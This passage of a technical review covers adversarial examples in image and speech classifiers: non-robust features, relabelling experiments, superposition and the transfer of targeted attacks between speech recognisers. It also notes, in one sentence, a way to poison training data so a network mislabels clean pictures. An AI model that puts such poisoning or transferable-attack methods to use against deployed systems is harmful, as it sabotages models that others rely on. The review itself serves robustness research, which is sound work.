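Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random scheme, every class is equally likely, so a picture's visible content does not help predict its new label. In the deterministic scheme, each class becomes the next one on the list, so every cat becomes "deer" and every deer becomes "dog". Visible content then predicts the new label perfectly during training, but a network that relied on it would call clean cats deer and get nearly every test picture wrong.

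| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine groups of animals, and its budget was 3. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10%.

The random scheme is evidence against the idea that perturbations exploit only accidents of one network, such as random weights that training never changed. If they did, the new network would learn patterns that don't distinguish clean cats from clean deer, and it would do no better than guessing. The deterministic scheme is also evidence against an explanation based on visible features, because it pairs those features with the wrong label. The new CIFAR-10 network gave clean pictures their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the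 time, so it relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see.

When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the pattern reversed. The new network gave the true label to 5.8% of clean pictures and the shifted label to 65.5%. This fits their account, because small perturbations can't change a robust network's features much.

Other groups have repeated the result on CIFAR-10, with varying accuracy. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) obtained 46.8% and 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. Using the deterministic scheme with larger budgets, Nakkiran obtained 33.2% with an L2 attack and 23.7% with an L∞ attack. In the L∞ case, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so networks don't always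 rely more on the brittle patterns than on the visible ones.

The random scheme also works on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five datasets that included scans, X-rays and tissue samples. The new networks did much better than guessing on all five. On tissue samples, for example, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

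Nakkiran points out that the deterministic result also implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker could make equally small changes to every CIFAR-10 training picture, leave all the labels correct, and cause the trained network to give shifted labels to 43.7% of clean pictures.

### Leakage and copying

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies from Ilyas's group. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questioned the random scheme. For example, if a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker might be able to shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature would average 0 without the attack. The attack moves each of these pictures towards "cat", which raises the average to 0.1. For pictures labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. A new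 network can learn from this small difference, even though the feature is robust.

Goh measured the leakage by training a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The model classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly when trained with random targets, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained with deterministic targets. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features alone can reach more than a third of it. A nonlinear model might extract more from robust features, so the leakage could be larger.

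Goh agrees with Engstrom and colleagues that this leakage doesn't undermine the deterministic scheme, where leaked robust features would have to outweigh much stronger ones that point to the wrong class. The medical results are less secure because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets.

The deterministic scheme also answers Goh's objection to the definition. If each non-robust feature mixed a robust, useful part with a brittle, useless part, the perturbation would reverse only the useless part. The new network would then link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on clean pictures.

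Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the new network might just be copying the old one, since networks can learn from many kinds of incorrectly labelled data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It could be copying features, but that is what they claim happens. The old network can only pass on features that work on clean pictures if it already has them.

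### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't contain non-robust features. His attack pushes one network towards the target class while pushing ten others, trained from different random starting weights, towards the correct class. The resulting perturbation exploits only what is peculiar to the first network.

With an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the first network on 98.6% of pictures, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of the perturbations also produced the target class in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran ran the deterministic relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The new network gave clean pictures the true label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the failure,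 and their networks' accuracy on clean pictures was 7.8% with deterministic targets and 11.3% with random ones.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted even the wrong labels misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01.

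The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Later, to fit the wrong labels, it had to change its answer sharply between nearly identical pictures. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a similar effect in another artificial problem. As label noise increased over a range, the error on unaltered test data stayed close to zero while the error under attack rose steeply.

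These results support a weak claim about non-robust features and refute a strong one. The weak claim is that useful non-robust features exist and that attacks can exploit them, so removing a model's flaws won't be enough to make it robust. Engstrom and colleagues say that they only ever intended this claim. The evidence from images supports it well, since several groups have now obtained above-chance accuracy with deterministic targets. Nakkiran's examples refute the strong claim that such features explain all adversarial examples.

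It is still unclear how much of the vulnerability comes from useful features. The relabelling experiment can't measure this, because a perturbation may contain both a useful pattern and one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network. A new network could learn from the useful pattern even if that pattern was too weak to have caused the original error.

Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate the share. For each attacked CIFAR-10 network, they trained four more from different random starting weights and measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of the four. They divided this change by the typical difference in average output between clean pictures of the two classes. A ratio near 0 means the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug. A ratio near 1 means the other networks respond as if the picture had changed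 class.

At a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful adversarial examples had a ratio below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So very small perturbations often exploit quirks of a single network, while attacks at the usual budget nearly always exploit something other networks share.

That shared weakness may not be a useful feature. The five networks could have acquired the same flaw because they had the same architecture, training method and training pictures. A ratio just above 0.1 is also a lenient standard, because the other networks' outputs may have changed only a little.

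Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes barely raise the loss, provides better evidence for two separate weaknesses. It cut the share of adversarial bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. Crawford and colleagues also attacked the network using only the gradients of the other networks, so the perturbation had to exploit shared weaknesses. The smallest successful perturbation had an average L2 norm of 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore removed mainly the bugs, while adversarial training also made the shared weaknesses harder to exploit. This doesn't rule out superposition, because a network that drops brittle features also has fewer features to fit into its dimensions.

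### What kind of patterns they are

A non-robust feature could be an artefact of the dataset, such as a faint trace of the camera that took most of the aeroplane pictures. Springer and colleagues argue that many are instead small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The network responds to that texture even though a person would need to see more of the dog to recognise it.

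To test this, they trained networks on pictures relabelled so that only non-robust features would help. They then altered the test pictures so that only the features a robust network uses should predict the label. If non-robust features were separate artefacts, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

With deterministic targets, the networks scored between 11% and 14% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 22% and 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. The test assumes that the altered pictures contain no useful non-robust features, but the results of Crawford and colleagues on robust datasets make that doubtful.

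Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are really useful. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using three methods that don't need labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and compared its accuracy on clean pictures with the accuracy from the same method trained on natural pictures.

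With the robust dataset, the networks kept at least 79% of that accuracy with every method. With the non-robust dataset, they kept 43% with the method that matches altered copies and 31% with the least successful method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

Part of this result follows from the design. The non-robust dataset consists of randomly chosen pictures with small changes that link them to their labels. Training without labels does little to make a network represent those changes, so the network mostly learns the visible content, which is unrelated to the labels. In the robust dataset, the visible content matches the labels, so the same methods do well. The experiment shows that a network's training task affects which brittle patterns it learns. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful simply if it predicts labels, and the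 experiment doesn't show that these patterns fail to do that.

Networks seem to gain accuracy from non-robust features when the test data resemble the training data. When Mouton and colleagues used adversarial training to discourage such features, accuracy on images of tissue samples fell from 89% to 76%, but accuracy on corrupted versions of those images, with changes such as blur or altered contrast, rose from 25% to 46%. The same pattern appeared in three of the other four datasets. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so these figures only roughly indicate what the features contribute.

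A feature that helps on average can still mislead a network on some clean pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and a robust network on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. The ordinary network classified 32% of this second group correctly once the fine detail was removed.

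Some of this recovery occurred because they chose only pictures that the ordinary network had misclassified, so no change could lower its score. Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail into other pictures, where it reproduced the original wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The misleading detail therefore seems to depend on the rest of the picture, rather than being a fixed pattern that indicates a class wherever it appears.

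### Shared features and transfer

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five architectures. They used one network to make deterministically relabelled pictures, then trained each architecture on them. The architectures that learned most from these pictures, measured by accuracy on clean ones, also tended to be the most vulnerable to perturbations transferred from that network. Five architectures are a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and a new network learns nothing from them.

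The features that networks share most may be slightly robust ones. Springer and colleagues computed perturbations on networks with different amounts of adversarial training and applied them to ordinary networks. Targeted perturbations rarely transferred from an ordinary network, but they transferred far more often from one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of about 1/16, an eighth of the usual budget. Untargeted perturbations transferred less well when the source network had much more adversarial training. Springer and colleagues suggest that each ordinary network learns its own subset of the many fragile details that predict a class, while a little adversarial training favours patterns that most networks use.

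Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. The brittle patterns two networks share therefore seem to depend on what the networks were trained to do as well as on the data. All of these experiments used images, but the relabelling procedure would also work on recordings. It could test whether speech recognisers have fewer brittle features in common than image models do.

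## Superposition of features inside the network

A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of patterns, robust or not, which it can do only if patterns share units. This sharing, called superposition, makes each pattern slightly activate others. An attacker could use a small perturbation to make many of these activations add up to a large error, even if every pattern the network uses is sensible.

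*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea in small artificial networks and suggested the link to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

### Features that share dimensions

In this account, a feature is a property of the input, and a layer represents it as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents k features. Write vⱼ for the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ for how strongly the feature is active. The layer's output is

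h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The next layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with vᵢ. This readout is

vᵢ·h = aᵢ + [ sum over j ≠ i of aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) ]

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with feature i. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the overlaps are zero. But m dimensions allow only m such directions, so if k is larger than m, some features must interfere.

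Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Sparse features are rarely active together, and subtracting a constant before the ReLU (a negative bias) removes most of the small false activations.

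### How small overlaps add up

Take three classes in two dimensions, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). Each aⱼ is the evidence for class j, and the network picks the class with the highest readout. The readouts for the first two classes are

class 1: a₁ + 0.71a₃  
class 2: a₂ − 0.71a₃

Suppose the evidence is (0.5, 0.6, 0), so the correct answer is class 2. An attacker changes it to (0.53, 0.57, 0.04). Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the readouts are now 0.56 for class 1 and 0.54 for class 2, so the network picks class 1. The attack works because evidence for class 3 raises the class 1 readout and lowers the class 2 readout, although it has no bearing on which of those two classes is correct. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.058, which is smaller than the 0.071 needed to make the evidence for classes 1 and 2 equal.

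The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 directions are spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.2. When three other features are fully active, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference is typically about 0.35. But an attacker can change each of the other 99 features by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its overlap. Each change adds only 0.02 to the readout, but together they add about 2, twice what the feature contributes when fully active.

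This is the linear account's summing argument with overlaps in place of weights, and it also depends on the norm. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, changing only the feature itself would add 0.1 to the readout, so the overlaps make the attack about 20 times as strong. Under an L2 budget, the overlaps only about double the effect, because the 99 small changes have an L2 norm of about 1, and a direct change of that length would add 1 to the readout.

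In both examples the attacker can change each feature directly, but an attacker on a real network can change only pixels or sound samples, and has to find a small perturbation that moves many internal features in the right directions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the errors build up from layer to layer, with the false activations in one layer acting as adversarial inputs to the next.

### Superposition and robustness in toy models

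Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. The adversarial perturbations had an L2 norm one tenth that of the average input.

Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment, using 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and a ReLU that reconstructs the features. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time. They measured superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. The attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error, with the same relative perturbation budget as before.

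Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a clear dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. But changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the correlation, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for the attack to act through.

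### The argmax task

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which the correct label is known even after an attack, so they can check whether a perturbation has changed it. Each class has its own group of inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1 and mostly zero. The correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses all the inputs into m dimensions and computes a score for each of the k classes.

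Write E for the matrix that compresses the inputs, and wₛ and wₜ for the directions along which the network reads the source and target classes. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by (wₜ − wₛ)·Eδ, so the best L2 perturbation points along

Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Stevinson and colleagues compared this direction with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine between them was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about 0. They conclude that PGD systematically exploits interference.

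The match is much weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. In a linear network, Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ) is the gradient of the score gap however the classes are arranged, and PGD follows gradients, so the cosine should be just as high in a network whose class directions are all at right angles to each other. Attacks that don't compute gradients matched less well. With 90 classes, the cosine was 0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs and 0.55 for a random search.

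Superposition does affect which inputs the attack changes. If the class directions are at right angles, the best perturbation changes only the evidence for the source and target classes. If the directions overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, as in the three-class example. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

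The success rate of the attacks is better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5% as the number of classes rose from five to 20.

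The number of classes can't explain most of the drop in robust accuracy. More classes give the network more wrong answers to choose from, which could make the task harder even without interference. But robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two.

The network without superposition is almost trivially robust, because it passes the evidence through unchanged and picks the largest total. Any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the correct one. The task has no brittle patterns or unused input directions, so little besides interference can make a network vulnerable. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can produce adversarial examples by itself, but not how much of an image or speech network's vulnerability comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues likewise call superposition sufficient for vulnerability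 but not necessary.

Even "sufficient" needs a qualification, because some overlapping arrangements are harmless in this task. If three classes in two dimensions point 120° apart, every pair has an overlap of −0.5, and the score of class i is

1.5aᵢ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

The second term is the same for all three classes, so the network always outputs the class with the most evidence, and no adversarial example exists. Interference changes the answer only if it affects the classes unequally. With four or more classes in two dimensions, a linear network can't avoid unequal interference, because two dimensions can't preserve all the differences in evidence between the classes.

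### Transfer between networks with similar arrangements

The same geometry gives an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best perturbation either. Two networks whose feature arrangements differ only by a rotation should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues found the rise in transfer from 5% to 98% when they tested this idea by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and few attacks transferred. When each input was coupled with one from another class, 33% of attacks transferred. In the last version, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. The networks then learned nearly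 the same arrangement, and almost all attacks transferred. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' patterns of overlaps rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three versions.

Part of this result also follows from arithmetic, since linear networks with the same overlaps have the same gradients. The experiment adds evidence that correlations in the training data can determine the arrangement of features. It also produces transfer without any features that are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas's group, because all the evidence in the task is genuine. The 5% case resembles the perturbations that Nakkiran built to exploit the peculiarities of one network.

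### Image transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues tested the account on images by training vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They inserted a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the gradients with respect to the pixels to calculate how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score. For every class except the source and target, they compared this push with the overlap between the class's direction and wₜ − wₛ. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255.

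| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of pushes and overlaps | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

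The correlation rose as the layer narrowed, as the account predicts, and the same happened on three other image datasets and with two other architectures. On CIFAR-100, for example, the correlation rose from 0.34 with 100 dimensions to 0.61 with 20.

But some of this correlation is unavoidable in a narrow layer. A class's score is the dot product of its direction with the layer's output, so both quantities measure how a movement in that layer lines up with the same class directions. To succeed, an attack must also move the output at least partly along wₜ − wₛ. Such a movement has little freedom to vary in other ways in two dimensions, but much more in ten. A useful control would compare successful attacks with random movements of the layer's output that produce the same change of class.

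The robust accuracies are harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on corrupted pictures follows accuracy on unaltered ones, while robust accuracy stays low at every width. They take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity. But widening the layer from two to ten dimensions removed most of the overlap between classes and raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Overlap between class directions therefore explains at most a small part of the widest network's vulnerability. Features in earlier layers could still overlap, but this experiment didn't measure them.

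Networks can also develop a bottleneck without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10. When they increased the weight decay, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities, although a higher correlation doesn't by itself make a network easier to attack.

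When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that differed between training runs. If adversarial examples still transfer between such networks, the arrangement of the final class directions can't be the reason. Shared features in earlier layers could be, but researchers would need to identify those features before they could test this.

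### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, we might expect networks that become robust to have less of it. Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training did reduce superposition in their toy networks, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's norm. Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with attacks limited to 10% of the norm, training on equal shares of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and in the networks they compared most closely, features interfered with each other half as much on average. Many of the robust networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

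Features per dimension is an imperfect measure here because it depends on the size of the weights. Shrinking every weight by 10% lowers it by 19% without changing which features overlap. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, provides a useful check by counting how many features the same kind of toy network drops altogether. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones.

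Elimadi then tested whether the dropped features were the non-robust ones. The test multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6, to serve as robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, to serve as non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level. At the two highest sparsity levels, ordinary networks kept all 100.

The attack's budget makes the exact match less surprising. The budget was a tenth of the average input norm, or about 0.9 to 1.4 for these data, while a weak feature can't exceed 0.2. The attacker could therefore erase or fake any of the 70 features with a small part of that budget, so keeping them would do little to help a network trained against such attacks. The experiment also involves reconstruction rather than classification, so Elimadi describes the link to non-robust features as an approximation.

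Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. If so, the network may be robust because it dropped those features, rather than because it has less superposition. The finding that robust networks have less superposition is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Nobody knows the true features of trained image networks, so researchers rely on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's output from a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained these autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard image network. Others had adversarially trained these versions on ImageNet with different limits on perturbation size. The reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks when the autoencoders could use the same number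 of directions per input. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other change that would lower the error.

Robust networks may ignore fine detail, which would make their layers' outputs vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much their features overlap. In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues also note that nobody has tested for such confounding factors.

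Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active on clean and attacked pictures. In ResNet18's last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once. FGSM raised it only to 128. The counts don't include pictures with random noise, so we can't tell whether the increase is specific to attacks.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to calculate each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation, and defined the effective number of features as

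F = exp(−[ sum over i of pᵢ log pᵢ ])

F is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to a factor of two on simple two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network can become robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, but otherwise has to drop some.

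These results refute the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. They are still compatible with interference causing errors, because a network could become more robust by replacing brittle features with sturdier ones or by arranging its features so that the overlaps do less harm. F measures how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap. The two ResNet-18 studies used different datasets and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether they measure the same property.

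### Varying superposition on its own

A decisive experiment would change how much the features overlap in a large trained network while keeping its size and training data the same, then measure robust accuracy. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this in real networks, and Bereska and colleagues list such interventions as future work. The September survey found that it was still unresolved how much superposition matters for the vulnerability of deep networks in general. The tests on transformers with a narrow layer come closest to the decisive experiment, but narrowing the layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

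Shi and colleagues describe a method that might help, which splits each unit into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero connections fixed. This reduces the mixing of features within units. However, random splits work almost as well as planned ones, and the reported gains are in accuracy rather than robustness.

The evidence on superposition comes from artificial lists of features and from image networks, and includes no tests on sound. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs represent, and researchers could add a narrow layer to an audio classifier in the same way.

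## Transfer of adversarial examples between speech recognisers

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks exploit brittle patterns in shared training data. If so, a perturbation made on one model should also fool another, whereas a perturbation that exploits accidents of a single network should not. Perturbations mostly do transfer between image models, but at first they seemed not to transfer between speech recognisers.

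*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, tries to explain why about 0% of targeted attacks had transferred between DeepSpeech-type recognisers, which many researchers have attacked. The failure was surprising because it occurred even between models trained on the same recordings with the same architecture, settings and random seed. Such models still differ slightly because graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order.

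These models trained on the same recordings, so they should have learned many of the same non-robust features. They also started from the same random weights, so any weights that training didn't change should have matched. Even so, one model's perturbation did not work on another. However, two models could share many weaknesses without sharing enough for an attack made on one to make the other output a whole chosen sentence.

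### Taking a small recogniser apart

When Abdullah and colleagues changed the parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, the transfer rate stayed at 0%. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. It has an MFCC front end followed by a recurrent network, which carries information from each frame to the next and helps assign a character to every frame.

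The researchers trained five copies of a speech recogniser with identical settings and attacked each one, trying to turn every digit into each of the other eight. An attack transferred if a second copy also output the chosen digit. They then changed one thing at a time, retrained five copies and repeated the attacks.

| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
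| None | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of the MFCC front end | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine digits | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of digits instead of recordings | 19% |

When the models gave one label for the whole recording, nearly every attack transferred, even though the input was still sound and the models still had a front end and a recurrent network. So none of these three things prevents transfer by itself. The front end and the recurrent network made transfer harder when the attack also had to control the character in every frame. Speaker recognition fits this pattern. Many speaker recognition models give one answer per recording, whatever the person says, and Abdullah and colleagues note that targeted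 attacks transfer between them.

The result for four digits is close to what we would expect if each digit transferred independently. If each transfers 42% of the time, all four transfer 0.42⁴ of the time, or about 3%. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Speech recognisers can therefore share a lot of weakness on single words even if whole sentences almost never transfer.

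The 19% for pictures was measured on a speech recogniser, so it doesn't show that images transfer worse than sound. The researchers flattened each 128 × 128 picture row by row into a list of 16,384 numbers, about as long as a one-second recording. Pixels that had been vertical neighbours ended up 128 places apart, and the recogniser's front end analysed the list as if it were sound. When the researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network of similar size on MNIST, every attack transferred. With one label per input and a suitable network, the transfer rates were 99% for sound and 100% for pictures.

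Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures. The attack on the recognisers penalised large perturbations but set no maximum size, so the perturbations may have been louder for some versions than for others. The five copies also started from the same random weights, so a transfer rate of 99% between them could come from either shared features in the data or starting weights that training never changed.

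Abdullah and colleagues also trained several full-size recognisers without a recurrent network on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of read audiobooks. No targeted attack transferred between them. They attributed this to the size of the models and the complexity of the output. They expected real recognisers to stay resistant to transfer because the properties that block it also improve accuracy.

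### Recognisers with self-supervised pretraining

That expectation was wrong for newer recognisers that use self-supervised pretraining before they learn from transcripts. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) studied these models in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They took 85 LibriSpeech sentences and gave each one a target sentence of similar length. Their attack had to work on both Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two pretrained models, and they kept the version of each perturbation that worked best on a third model. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 30 decibels.

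They then gave the altered recordings to 12 other models. They scored the results as 1 minus the word error rate against the target sentence, with a minimum of zero. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the target sentence.

On six pretrained models, the score was between 50% and 81%, so the attack often put more than half of the chosen sentence into the transcript. A HuBERT model with a billion weights had the highest score, so size alone doesn't prevent transfer. Four models without self-supervised pretraining scored under 8%. Even those scores may overstate the attacker's control, because they fell to between 1% and 4% when the perturbation was louder.

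Part of the success came from the language models attached to some recognisers, which favour likely sequences of English words. The target sentences were ordinary English, so a language model could change a nearly correct transcription into the target. Without a language model, the six pretrained models scored between 40% and 64%.

These results are hard to explain by shared training data alone. Three of the four models without pretraining were trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech as the two source models, and they scored 6–7%. One pretrained model scored 20%, although it was trained on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, with only an hour of LibriSpeech to adjust its last layer. Shared data probably still helped, since the six highest-scoring models were all pretrained on LibriSpeech or a larger collection of similar recordings.

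The pretrained models also had similar architectures, which could have caused the transfer. To check this, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 networks without pretraining. They used a simpler attack with one source model and counted matching characters instead of words. Unrelated sentences match by about 15–20% on this measure, so only higher scores suggest success.

Attacks made on well-trained pretrained models scored 25–47% on other, separately pretrained Wav2Vec2 models, but only 7–11% on the two models trained from scratch. Attacks made on the models trained from scratch scored about 3% on the pretrained ones. Between the two models trained from scratch, attacks scored 19% in one direction and 23% in the other, roughly the score for unrelated sentences.

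There is good evidence that pretraining itself makes a recogniser more vulnerable to transferred attacks. The networks trained from scratch were less accurate, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the smaller one had a word error rate of 11.3% on clean speech, close to the 11.1% of a pretrained model that had seen only ten hours of transcripts. An attack from the same source scored 43% on the pretrained model and 11% on the smaller network.

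However, pretraining alone was not enough for attacks to transfer well. Perturbations made on the ten-hour model scored only 6% and 13% on two larger pretrained models. When scores were counted in whole words, no attack between separately pretrained Wav2Vec2 models in this comparison scored above 11%. The much higher scores in the main experiment therefore also depended on the stronger attack.

Pretrained recognisers seem no easier to fool than others when attacked directly, so greater fragility probably doesn't explain why attacks transferred to them. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked several recognisers with a method that makes the perturbation as quiet as it can. Three pretrained Wav2Vec2 models needed slightly louder perturbations (an SNR of 32–35 decibels) than two transformer recognisers without pretraining (37–40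 decibels).

### How much the attacker asks for

Olivier and colleagues proposed that the more precisely an attack specifies the output, the worse it transfers. They tested this by making the target harder for images and easier for speech.

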